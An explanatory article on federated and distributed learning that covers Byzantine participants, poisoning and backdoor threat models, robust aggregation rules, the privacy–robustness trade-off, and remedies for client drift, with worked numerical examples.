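# Byzantine attacks, convergence and the privacy–security trade-off in distributed and federated learning

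## What distributed and federated learning are, and three ways they fail

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer works on its own share of the data, and the computers exchange corrections to the model. In an ordinary data centre, one owner controls every machine and can shuffle the data evenly among them. Federated learning is the variant in which the data belong to the parties who hold them, such as phone owners, hospitals or companies, and stay where they are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to use what people type and photograph to improve keyboards and photo apps, without uploading any of it. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, trace the underlying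 aim of using people's data without collecting it to cryptographic work of the early 1980s on computing with encrypted data.

The organiser of a federated run cannot inspect the data, often does not control the machines, and has to judge each participant's work by the corrections they send. Most of the difficulties in this subject follow from these limits.

### One round of training

Here, a model is a vector w of d numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are on the data. The gradient of the loss is a vector of d slopes, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats such steps, estimating each gradient from a small random batch of data.

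Now let n participants hold m data points each. (Papers also call them clients, workers, nodes or peers.) If $\ell(w; z_{ij})$ is the loss of model w on participant i's j-th data point, the goal is to minimise the average over everyone:

$$F(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(w), \qquad F_i(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(w; z_{ij}).$$

The designer of the run also has to choose f, the maximum number of participants that may misbehave. At least n − f participants are then honest, and only their average loss matters.

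Avent and colleagues break a round into five steps. The server, which coordinates the run, selects available participants; a phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends them the current model $w_t$ and a training program. Each participant uses its own data to compute an update, a vector of d numbers. The server collects the updates, often leaving out stragglers, and combines them, normally by averaging. It then uses the result to update the model to $w_{t+1}$, from which the next round starts.

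In distributed SGD the update is a gradient. Participant i computes $g_i^t$, its estimate of $\nabla F_i(w_t)$, and the server applies

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i^t,$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If every participant uses all its data, the average is exactly the gradient of F, and the round makes the same step that a single computer holding all nm data points would make.

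That is a lot of traffic for one small step. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, while computation on the phone cost almost nothing by comparison. Their method, federated averaging (FedAvg), therefore has each participant take several steps, say H of them, before it sends anything:

$$w_i^{t,0}=w_t, \qquad w_i^{t,k+1}=w_i^{t,k}-\eta\,g_i(w_i^{t,k}) \quad \text{for } k=0,\dots,H-1,$$

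$$\Delta_i^t=w_i^{t,H}-w_t, \qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i^t.$$

Here $g_i(w)$ is participant i's gradient at w, estimated on a fresh batch, and the update is $\Delta_i^t$, the change that local training made to the model. The new model is simply the average of the n locally trained ones. With H = 1 the method reduces to distributed SGD. H can be large: a participant that goes through 600 examples 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps. If the server selects only some participants, the average runs over those, and if they hold unequal amounts of data, each counts in proportion to its share. (Readers who go to the original paper should know that its n counts data points and its K counts participants.)

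Averaging separately trained neural networks does not in general give a useful model, but it can when the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own sample of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg gives every participant the same starting parameters $w_t$ in each round, and in McMahan and colleagues' experiments it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronous SGD. The two samples of digits came from the same source, however. When participants' data differ, long local training pulls their models apart, an error known as client drift.

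### Four settings

The same formulas describe very different systems. The problems that matter and the defences available depend on how many participants there are and whether anyone knows who they are.

Avent and colleagues call federated learning on phones cross-device learning, and put the population at a million to ten billion devices. Between 50 and 5,000 of them take part in each round, and a model needs about 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part only once, the server cannot address it individually, and 5% or more of the phones selected drop out before they finish. The server therefore has no history it can use to tell a reliable phone from a hostile one. Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-documented deployment. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data now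 combine federated learning with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the result can depend on any one person's data.

**Institutions under contract.** In the cross-silo setting, typically 2 to 100 organisations take part. They are nearly always online, known by name, and able to join every round. Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle, describes an alliance of four American cancer centres that is trying out eight pilot projects this way. One aims to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit from early radiation. Each centre trains the model on about 70% of its de-identified records and sends back the parameters for merging; the remaining 30% are used to test the result. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) presents a commercial service in which hospitals train locally and Apheris combines their parameters in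 a German cloud. Apheris also runs a network in which nine pharmaceutical companies jointly train models of molecular structure. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* reports that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, average the parameters of a shared language model under a single memorandum of understanding that covers data management and weight transfers.

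In a **network with no server**, each participant exchanges parameters only with a few neighbours. It takes a local training step, averages its model with theirs, and repeats. This procedure is called gossip. At any moment the n participants hold slightly different models, which should gradually converge on one. Removing the server eliminates a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck, but some central authority still has to choose the model and its settings, and find out what went wrong when training fails. In 2019 Avent and colleagues listed the approach among research areas that might shape later production systems, and it remains mainly a subject of research.

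**Strangers lending computers.** Here the scarce resource is hardware. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a language model with d = 72 billion parameters, trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) by contributors who could join and leave without anyone's approval. The organisers expected each contributor to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. In each round, a contributor took 30 local steps and uploaded a heavily compressed update. A validator chose which updates to count, and every contributor then applied the same average. Most of the training text came from the web and the organisers distributed it themselves, so privacy was hardly at stake, but they had to check whether contributors had done the work at all.

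### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals of the Byzantine army camped around an enemy city. They can communicate only by messenger and must agree on one plan, but some of them are traitors. A good procedure must bring all the loyal generals to the same decision and keep a small number of traitors from causing them to adopt a bad plan, whatever the traitors do.

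The problem is hard because a traitor can tell different generals different things. In a group of one commander and two lieutenants, the first lieutenant may receive an order to attack while the second reports being told to retreat. Either the commander or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to obey the order. But the second lieutenant must reason the same way, so a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat. Lamport and colleagues show that with ordinary messages, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. With signed messages that nobody can forge, a solution exists for any number of traitors.

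The parable was always about computers, in particular about broken components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. A system that withstands any message a traitor could send also withstands any message from a faulty part, even though the part has no intentions, so its designer doesn't have to list the ways parts can break. The term "Byzantine" kept this broad meaning in machine learning. In *ByzFL*, a software library for testing defences, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) count hardware and software failures, corrupted local data and malicious intent all as Byzantine.

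An honest server removes one of the generals' two difficulties, conflicting messages, because it receives one vector from each participant and sends the same model back to all. In a network without a server, this difficulty returns. The other difficulty is combining n reports so that a few bad ones cannot decide the outcome. For this, Lamport and colleagues proposed a majority vote or a median. They observed that a few traitors can tip a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and they argued that in that case neither plan can be called bad. This argument doesn't carry over to training, where honest participants with different data are often divided and an attacker who exploits the division can do real damage.

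### Three failures and the conflict between their remedies

With plain averaging, a single participant can set the result to any value. Suppose nine of ten hospitals send an update of 1 for some parameter and the tenth sends −1,009. The average is −100, and all ten receive a ruined model. In general, if there are n participants and the other updates add up to S, a participant who sends nv − S makes the average equal to v. A sign error or an overflow in one hospital's software could do similar harm without any attacker. A robust aggregation rule is one that limits the effect of f bad updates. The median, for example, would have given 1 here. Attackers who stay close to the honest values are harder to stop.

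Training can also go wrong when everyone is honest. For example, when a children's hospital and a clinic for the elderly train one model to read bone scans, their updates push many parameters in opposite directions and largely cancel, so the shared model may serve both groups of patients badly. Such differences are normal on phones, since each phone holds one person's words and pictures. McMahan and colleagues note that speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different times, so successive rounds may draw on different populations. Robust rules can make matters worse because, as González and colleagues warn, they may discard honest updates as outliers. If the tenth hospital in the earlier example is the only one for children, and its honest update is −5, the median ignores it just as it ignored −1,009.

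The third failure is that updates can reveal private training data, even though the data never leave the device or institution that holds them. For example, a phone might use a simple text model with one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and send the gradient computed on everything its owner has typed. The gradient is zero for every word the owner never used, so the non-zero entries show which words the owner typed. McMahan and colleagues, who gave this example, added that networks in which every parameter depends on every input are harder to attack but not safe. Later work on gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training data from updates, confirmed this. An update can never contain more information than the data it was computed from, but that is a weak assurance when the data are medical records.

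The remedies conflict because a robust rule has to compare individual updates, while privacy measures hide or blur them. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In the example of the ten hospitals, the server would receive a total of −1,000. This would show that something was wrong but not who had sent the false update, and the server could not compute a median. Differential privacy adds random noise. If each hospital blurs its own update by several hundred in either direction before sending it, a false −300 no longer stands out. Differences between honest participants widen the spread and give an attacker more room. Part of this conflict comes from the limits of present methods, and part is mathematically unavoidable. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, cite a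 lower bound on the error of any method that estimates an average while participants trust nobody with their unblurred updates. One term in it grows with the malicious share of participants, f/n, and with 1/ε², where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. When that term dominates, halving ε at the same accuracy cuts the share of malicious participants that the system can tolerate to a quarter. The bound rests on worst-case assumptions, and a server or intermediary that participants can partly trust may allow a better trade-off.

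## Deciding whom to trust and how many participants may be malicious

Every defence relies on assumptions about the attacker and can fail if they don't hold, so anyone planning a training run should write them down before choosing a defence. Security researchers call this list a threat model. It covers what an attacker wants, knows and controls, how far participants can trust the server, and who may join. The limit f on the number of malicious participants follows from these assumptions.

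### The assumptions to write down

An untargeted attack makes the model worse on all inputs. A targeted attack aims at particular inputs or classes, and a backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A model with a backdoor can score normally on ordinary test data, so a defence that preserves accuracy may still let backdoors through.

Anyone who controls a participant's software can read the current model whenever the server sends it. Other participants' updates are harder to obtain. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) list what the best-known attacks require. An attacker can send random noise, or reverse the sign of an update, without any outside information. Inner product manipulation requires the honest participants' updates, because it sends their average with the sign reversed. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*,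 Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume an attacker has these updates, partly because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest participant and might then miss the deadline. A common compromise, used in *FLAegis* (2025), is to assume that malicious participants can see one another's updates but nobody else's.

The server rarely knows how many attackers there are or what they will do. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that even defences that don't require this information often rely on unstated assumptions about it. For example, a rule that looks for updates of unusual length assumes that attackers change the length.

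A data poisoner can supply false training examples but leaves the genuine training program to compute the update, whereas a model poisoner controls the program itself and can send any vector.

The server may be trusted, honest-but-curious (it follows the protocol, but its operator tries to learn private data from the updates it receives) or malicious. Work on robust aggregation normally assumes an honest server, because the operator of a malicious one can discard every update and send out any model. A threat model also needs to state separately whether the server may collude with participants. If ten hospitals use secure aggregation and nine of them give their own updates to the server's operator, the operator can subtract these from the sum to recover the tenth hospital's update. A colluding operator can also select the malicious participants in every round.

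**Identities.** In a Sybil attack, one person registers many participants. Unless something makes registration difficult or expensive, the attacker decides how large f is.

### Why half is the limit

Suppose ten participants are learning a single parameter. Five send updates that fit a best value of 0, the other five send updates that fit a best value of 1,000, and one of the two groups is malicious. The correct answer is the honest group's value, but the server receives the same updates whichever group is honest. A rule that uses only the updates must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and in one of them that answer is wrong by at least 500. The attackers could also have imitated participants whose best value is a million, so no such rule can guarantee any limit on the error. The attack is even easier with more than five attackers.

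When honest participants' data differ, the limit is lower still. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) describes the difference with two numbers, G and B: the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean is at most G² + B² times the squared length of the mean. B thus measures the part of the disagreement that grows with the gradient. No algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for all such problems unless

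$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

This is one half for B = 0, a third for B = 1 and a sixth for B = 2.

A server can overcome these limits only with information beyond the updates that participants send. In FLTrust, for example, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and uses it to judge the others. Such a dataset may be hard to get in a system designed to leave data with the participants.

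If the server samples participants, the malicious share of each round's sample is what matters. Suppose a fifth of a large population is malicious. In a sample of 50, attackers make up half or more about twice in a million rounds. In a sample of 10, this happens in about 3% of rounds.

### The case that the threat had been overstated

Researchers long assumed that a single bad participant can defeat plain averaging, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) called this well known. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that this doesn't hold for large production systems.

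They objected mainly to the values assumed for f. The leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious, and defences allowed for up to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. At the study's price of about $25 per device, buying them would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could instead use a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, but would have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with a changing app. The same access could also be used for bank fraud or ransomware instead. An insider at the app's maker might compromise a double-digit percentage of devices, but would then probably control the server as well.

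Shejwalkar and colleagues combined three choices (data or model poisoning, with or without sight of the model, once or repeatedly) into eight threat models, and kept two for untargeted attacks:

- A data poisoner never sees the model and prepares false data once, before training. This attacker needs no access to the phone's internals and might reach 0.1% of participants.
- A model poisoner breaks into devices, sees the model whenever the server selects one of them, and adapts the false updates as training proceeds. Break-ins are expensive, so the realistic share is about 0.01%.

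They dropped the other six as impossible or pointless. For instance, an attacker who controls the update can always see the model, and there is nothing to adapt to if the attacker can't see it.

They then simulated both attackers on three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters, 34,000 participants), CIFAR10 (small photographs, 1,000 participants) and Purchase (shopping records, 5,000 participants). Their introduction gives these accuracies under plain averaging:

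| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% data poisoners | 0.01% model poisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures need careful reading for two reasons. For FEMNIST, the same paper's results section reports a loss of about 2 points from model poisoners and 5 from data poisoners, starting from 82.3%. For CIFAR10, 0.01% of the 1,000 participants is a tenth of a participant, so it cannot describe a fixed set of hijacked devices.

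The way accuracy was measured matters more, because each figure is the highest that the model reached in any round. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that under plain averaging, learning stops as soon as the server selects a model poisoner. FEMNIST training ran for 500 rounds with 50 participants each, so if 0.01% of participants were model poisoners, the server would select one 2.5 times per run on average, and at least once in about 92% of runs. The reported accuracy therefore probably depends largely on how far training got before the server first selected one. To recover that accuracy in practice, an operator would have to notice the damage and return to an earlier model. With 5,000 participants per round, the upper end of the range that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives for phones, about 39% of rounds would include a model poisoner.

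The evidence for defences that need little computation is stronger. Norm bounding shrinks any update whose length exceeds a threshold, and takes the server hardly more computation than averaging. Realistic attackers lowered accuracy by at most about one point on all three datasets when the server used norm bounding or either of two more elaborate rules. With norm bounding, accuracy fell by less than 5 points over 5,000 rounds when 0.1% of participants were model poisoners, ten times the realistic share. Limiting how many examples each participant may use also helps against data poisoners. Those in the table above had 20,000 to 50,000 false examples each, while an honest participant in FEMNIST or CIFAR10 had 20 to 50 examples on average.

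Some defences do more harm than a realistic attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules on CIFAR10 with no attackers present:

| Rule | What it does | Accuracy | Server's work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Averages all updates | 86.6% | d |
| Norm bounding | Shortens long updates, then averages | 86.6% | d |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values of each parameter | 86.6% | dn log n |
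| Multi-Krum | Averages updates that lie close together | 86.2% | dn² |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 84.2% | dn log n |
| Bulyan | Filters whole updates | 81.1% | dn² |
| Krum | Keeps one central update | 46.9% | dn² |
| Sign voting | Takes a majority vote on each direction | 35.1% | d |

Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, 11 of which listed no protection against poisoning.

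Shejwalkar and colleagues considered model poisoning impractical when the participants are institutions, because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run bank or hospital and keep access, or a member would have to violate its contract. In their simulations, false data from a small share of the institutions' customers or patients had a negligible effect, even under plain averaging.

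### What the low estimates leave out

A fall from 83.4% to 73.4% is significant by Shejwalkar and colleagues' own standard. In explaining why untargeted attacks matter, they call a smaller drop on FEMNIST, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant in production because a competitor could profit from it and the victim might never know that a better model had been possible.

They also left out backdoors, and acknowledge in an appendix that simple false labels can plant one despite leading defences. Chen and colleagues tested backdoors with 1% to 10% of participants malicious, random selection of participants and no robust aggregation rule. Many attacks that looked reliable in idealised tests became erratic. On Texas100, a dataset of tabular records, one attack remained consistently effective while three others did much worse. Several attacks still succeeded on photographs and text. When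 f is low, backdoors are therefore a greater concern than a general loss of accuracy.

The estimates for phones also assume that the operator can keep fake participants out. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, agree that this is reasonable for Gboard or Apple's Siri, but not for apps built on less secure platforms, social networks full of fake accounts, or cameras and routers that already belong to botnets. They assumed that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred runs the target application, so an attacker would pay $100 for a participant with real data and $1 for a fake one.

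In one CIFAR10 simulation, the server combined updates using the median. When 10% of participants were malicious, fake participants costing $112 reduced accuracy to 49.04%, and hijacked real participants costing $10,000 reduced it to 33.10%. When 20% were malicious, the attacker could hijack one real participant, train an image generator on its data and use the generated images as data for 249 fakes. This cost $250 and reduced accuracy to 13.29%, where guessing would give 10%. Using only hijacked participants cost $20,000 and reduced accuracy to 10.61%. The prices are assumptions, but their ratio shows why identity checks protect the system more than any choice of f, the assumed number of malicious participants. Without identity checks, an attacker facing 1,000 honest participants needs only 1,000 fakes to make up half of all participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues would answer that a service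 with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning.

Restricting the attacker to false data may also protect less than it seems to. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied systems in which each user has a personal model linked to a shared one. They proved that if false gradients can steer the shared model to some target, false data can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The proof requires convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which deep networks do not have. It also assumes the attacker can supply as much data as necessary, so limiting the number of examples might block the attack.

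Researchers later proposed attacks that they claim work under realistic conditions. In *BadSampler* by Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024), the attacker leaves data and labels untouched and changes only which examples the training program reads and when, so that the model forgets what it has learned. The attack caused an 8.98% drop in accuracy against FLTrust. But Liu and colleagues assume that up to 10% of participants may be malicious, and an attacker must control the training program to change the order of the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic share of such attackers at 0.01%, a thousand times lower.

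*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes a different obstacle, the need to coordinate a botnet. Its attackers never communicate. Each one uses the changes in the models it has received to work out how far it can deviate. With 20% of participants malicious, the attack lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by 7 to 81 percentage points, depending on the defence, and the loss was smallest with FLTrust. Malware could spread such an attack without a command centre, but to reach 20% of a billion phones it would still have to infect 200 million. Neither attack makes a large f plausible for a well-guarded keyboard app. They are more relevant to systems with fewer participants or weaker checks.

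When there are few participants, one attacker is a large share of them. One bad member makes f/n 11% among nine companies, 25% among four hospitals and 33% among three laboratories. With two institutions, one bad member makes f/n 50%, and comparing their updates cannot show which one is wrong. A contract makes malice unlikely, but it does not prevent software faults, which also count as Byzantine.

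### A trust statement for each setting

The entries below are starting points that a designer should adjust to the system at hand.

| Assumption | Phones | Institutions under contract | Network with no server | Strangers lending computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Backdoor, or lower accuracy | Mostly faults; possibly a rival's advantage | Backdoor, or lower accuracy | Credit for work not done; sabotage |
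| Knowledge | Current model and rule | Current model and rule | Neighbours' models and the rule | Current model, rule and public data |
| Control | False data on 0.1% of phones, altered updates on 0.01% | Any update from one member | Any message, different for each neighbour | Any update, under many names |
| Limit | f = 5 in a round of 1,000 | f = 1, with at least three members | Under half of each honest participant's neighbours | Under half of the verified work |
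| Server | Honest but curious | Honest but curious | None; neighbours may be curious | Validator honest |
| Collusion | Among phones, not with the server | Host may share what it sees with a member | Among all malicious participants | Among contributors, not with the validator |
| Identities | Device checks keep fakes rare | Known by contract | Fixed membership list | Unlimited; influence depends on checked work |

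For phones, the two shares give an average of 1.1 malicious participants per round of 1,000, and about one round in a thousand has more than five. The institutional limit assumes that honest members broadly agree. With f = 1, four members can tolerate B² below 2, but three can tolerate only B² below 1. In a network with no server, limiting the total number of attackers is not enough, because three attackers among 100 participants can surround someone who has only three neighbours. Among strangers, counting names does not limit an attacker, so the statement has to limit something that costs the attacker money, such as computation that the validator has checked.

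## Getting honest participants to converge

Even with no attacker, training can converge to the wrong model or fail to converge. Each participant estimates its gradient from a small batch, which adds noise. Participants hold different data, so taking many local steps causes client drift. Some participants miss a round, slow ones return updates for a model the server has already replaced, and compression discards part of every message.

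Noise is the mildest of these errors because it largely averages out. If the errors of n participants are independent, their average has 1/n of the variance of a single participant's error. A small effect remains, however. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) shows that with several local steps, noise can shift the point where FedAvg settles even when all participants have the same kind of data. Differences in data are more serious because they push the model the same way every round.

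### Client drift in numbers

In a simple example, two participants train a model with a single parameter w. Participant 1 has the loss ½w², with its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 1. Participant 2 has the loss ½·4(w − 10)², with its minimum at 10 and a curvature of 4. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. The average loss has slope ½[w + 4(w − 10)], which is zero at w = 8, the value that training should reach.

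Let participant i have curvature $a_i$ and optimum $w_i^*$. Each local step of size η multiplies its distance from that optimum by $1-\eta a_i$. A participant that starts from w therefore reaches, after H steps,

$$w_i^{H}=w_i^*+(1-\eta a_i)^H\,(w-w_i^*).$$

FedAvg stops moving when the changes $w_i^H-w$ add up to zero. Each change equals $p_i(w_i^*-w)$ with $p_i=1-(1-\eta a_i)^H$, so the model settles at

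$$w_\infty=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,w_i^*}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

This is an average of the two optima with weights $p_i$. With one local step, the weights are ηa₁ and ηa₂, in the ratio 1 to 4, so the average is 8. As the number of local steps H grows, both weights approach 1 and the average approaches 5, the midpoint of the two optima. With η = 0.1 and H = 10, the weights are 0.651 and 0.994, and the model converges to 6.04.

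| Local steps per round | Settles at | Rounds from w = 0 to within 0.01 of that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 24 |
| 2 | 7.71 | 13 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.04 | 4 |
| 20 | 5.32 | 3 |

More local steps thus lead faster to a worse answer. For the first four rounds, ten local steps bring the model closer to 8 than one step does, but from the fifth round on, one step brings it closer. Starting at the right answer, w = 8, doesn't help either. Ten local steps take participant 1 to 2.79 and participant 2 to 9.99, and the server averages these to 6.39.

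In this example, drift occurs only because the participants differ in both their optima and their curvatures. If participant 2 also had curvature 1, the joint optimum would be 5 and FedAvg would find it for any H. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) bounds the error for quadratic losses by a constant times $G_*\tau/(L\mu)$. Here $G_*$ is the heterogeneity at the joint optimum (the root mean square length of the participants' gradients there), τ measures how much their curvatures differ, and L and μ are the largest and smallest curvature. The error is therefore zero if either $G_*$ or τ is zero.

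Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, derived the exact worst-case error for quadratic losses. When participants train all the way to their own optima, the error is at most $G_*(L-\mu)/(2\mu L)$. In the example, the gradients at 8 are 8 and −8, so $G_*$ = 8 and the bound is 3, exactly the distance from 8 to 5. Wang also proved that faster convergence necessarily increases the worst-case error for a broad class of methods that treat every participant alike and carry no corrections from one round to the next. Plain local steps achieve the best possible trade-off between speed and worst-case error within that class.

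### Correcting the drift

The simplest remedy is a smaller step size. *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021) cites the result that on quadratic losses the error grows in proportion to η(H − 1). With η = 0.01 and H = 10, the example settles at 7.78 instead of 6.04. But it takes 28 rounds to get there, whereas single steps of 0.1 reach 8 in 24 rounds, with a tenth of the computation per round. *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) shows that with more than one local step, FedAvg can miss the optimum at any fixed step size, but a step size that decays towards zero removes the error. The organiser can therefore start with large steps for speed and shrink them later, though the final phase will be slow.

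FedProx, which *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) introduced, penalises each participant for moving away from the server's model. In round t, participant i looks for the y that minimises

$$F_i(y)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert y-w_t\rVert^2.$$

If both participants in the example solve this exactly, the weights become $a_i/(a_i+\lambda)$. With λ = 1 the model settles at 6.15 after about 7 rounds, and with λ = 10 at 7.59 after about 32. The penalty reduces the error but does not remove it. Wang shows that FedProx and plain local steps have the same worst-case trade-off between speed and error. FedProx adds a setting to tune but no traffic. It also lets a slow device stop early and send what it has.

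SCAFFOLD changes the direction of the local steps. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, give each participant a stored vector $c_i$, called a control variate, that estimates its own gradient. The server stores the average, c. Participant i starts from the server's model and repeats

$$y_i\leftarrow y_i-\eta\,\bigl(g_i(y_i)-c_i+c\bigr).$$

The correction subtracts what is peculiar to participant i and adds what is common to everyone. After H steps the participant replaces $c_i$ with

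$$c_i-c+\frac{w_t-y_i}{H\eta},$$

which is the average of its own gradients along the path it has just taken. At w = 8 in the example, the right control variates are 8 and −8, and they cancel the two gradients exactly, so neither participant moves. With all control variates starting at zero, η = 0.1 and H = 10, successive rounds take the model from 0 to 4.97, 6.85, 7.57 and 7.84. It comes within 0.01 of the right answer in seven rounds.

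In the original SCAFFOLD, the server sends c with the model and each participant returns the change in $c_i$ with its update, which doubles traffic in both directions. Each participant must also store d extra numbers between rounds. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which participants compute their corrections from the new global model. When everyone takes part, this version works without sending a second vector.

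SCAFFOLD can need far fewer rounds than FedAvg. On strongly convex losses (those with curvature of at least some μ > 0 everywhere), the number of rounds needed to bring the typical distance from the optimum down to ε is proportional to 1/ε for FedAvg and to log(1/ε) for SCAFFOLD. Reducing that distance tenfold therefore takes ten times as many rounds with FedAvg, but only a fixed number of extra rounds with SCAFFOLD. Mangold and colleagues also proved that each participant's share of the computation falls as more participants join, up to a limit. A small error from gradient noise remains, and adding participants does not reduce it.

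Server momentum smooths the server's steps without changing local training. If Δ is the average update, the server computes v ← βv + Δ and then w ← w + v, so a share β of the previous movement carries over. The server must store one extra vector and tune one more setting. Momentum does not remove drift in the example, because w stops moving only when v, and hence Δ, is zero, which again happens at 6.04. It helps more when successive rounds draw on different participants. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), 5% of participants joined each round and made one pass over their images. As participants' data became less alike, accuracy under FedAvg fell to about 35%, but with server momentum it stayed above 75%. Centralised training reached 86%.

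Participants can also apply momentum during their local steps, by mixing each gradient with the average direction of the previous round. *Momentum Benefits Non-IID Federated Learning Simply and Provably* (2023) proves that this version converges however much the participants' gradients differ.

### Absent participants, stale updates and compressed messages

Suppose the server in the example selects one of the two participants at random each round. From w = 8, one local step leads to 7.2 or 8.8, and ten steps lead to 2.79 or 9.99. The model never settles, even though neither gradient is noisy. If the server selects S of n participants, Karimireddy and colleagues' bound for FedAvg includes an error term proportional to (1 − S/n)G²/S. Selecting more participants reduces this term, but taking more local steps does not.

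SCAFFOLD replaces this term with a delay of about n/S rounds, the average time between one participant's appearances. This suits hospitals, which can take part repeatedly, but a phone that takes part only once can't reuse its control variate. *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (2020) compared SCAFFOLD's guarantee with that of mini-batch SGD, in which participants compute all their gradients at the server's model. When gradients are noise-free and participants' data are very different, SCAFFOLD's guarantee is worse if the average participant appears in far fewer than n rounds.

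Absences that are not random change the objective that training minimizes. If participant 2 responds half as often as participant 1, training moves toward the optimum of 2F₁ + F₂, which is 6.67, and smaller steps do not correct this. Unequal amounts of local work have a similar effect. If participant 1 takes ten local steps for each one that participant 2 takes, and the steps are very small, the result moves to 2.86. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) proposes FedNova, which divides each update by the number of local steps behind it before averaging. In the same paper's simulations, a method related to SCAFFOLD that assumes equal numbers of steps diverged when these numbers varied at random.

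Waiting for the slowest participant wastes time, so in asynchronous SGD the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives and sends the new model only to the participant that sent the gradient. The other participants are still working on old models, so their gradients will be stale. *Rescaled Asynchronous SGD* (Mahran, Maranjyan and Richtárik, 2026) shows that asynchronous SGD is also biased towards fast participants. If participant 1 is four times as fast as participant 2, the model in the example moves towards 5 instead of 8.

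A common response is to give stale gradients less weight. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) points out that this reduces the error from staleness but leaves the bias. It can even increase the bias, because the stalest gradients come from slow participants, who already have too little influence. Mahran and colleagues instead make each participant's step size proportional to its computing time, so participant 1 would take steps a quarter as large as participant 2's. The method stores no extra gradients and leaves no participant idle.

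When high accuracy is required, the time the method needs depends on the participants' average computing time, not the longest. If nine participants need one minute each and a tenth needs ten, the average is 1.9 minutes, while the longest is 10. The proof assumes that computing times are constant and that, for any two participants, one time is a whole multiple of the other. The method also worked in experiments with fluctuating times.

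Compression reduces traffic, for example by sending only the largest entries of an update. Error feedback stores what compression left out and adds it to the next message. With compression C and stored remainder $e_i$, participant i sends $m_i=C(e_i+\eta g_i)$ and keeps $e_i+\eta g_i-m_i$ as the new remainder. The server subtracts the average message from the model. Each participant has to store one vector for the remainder.

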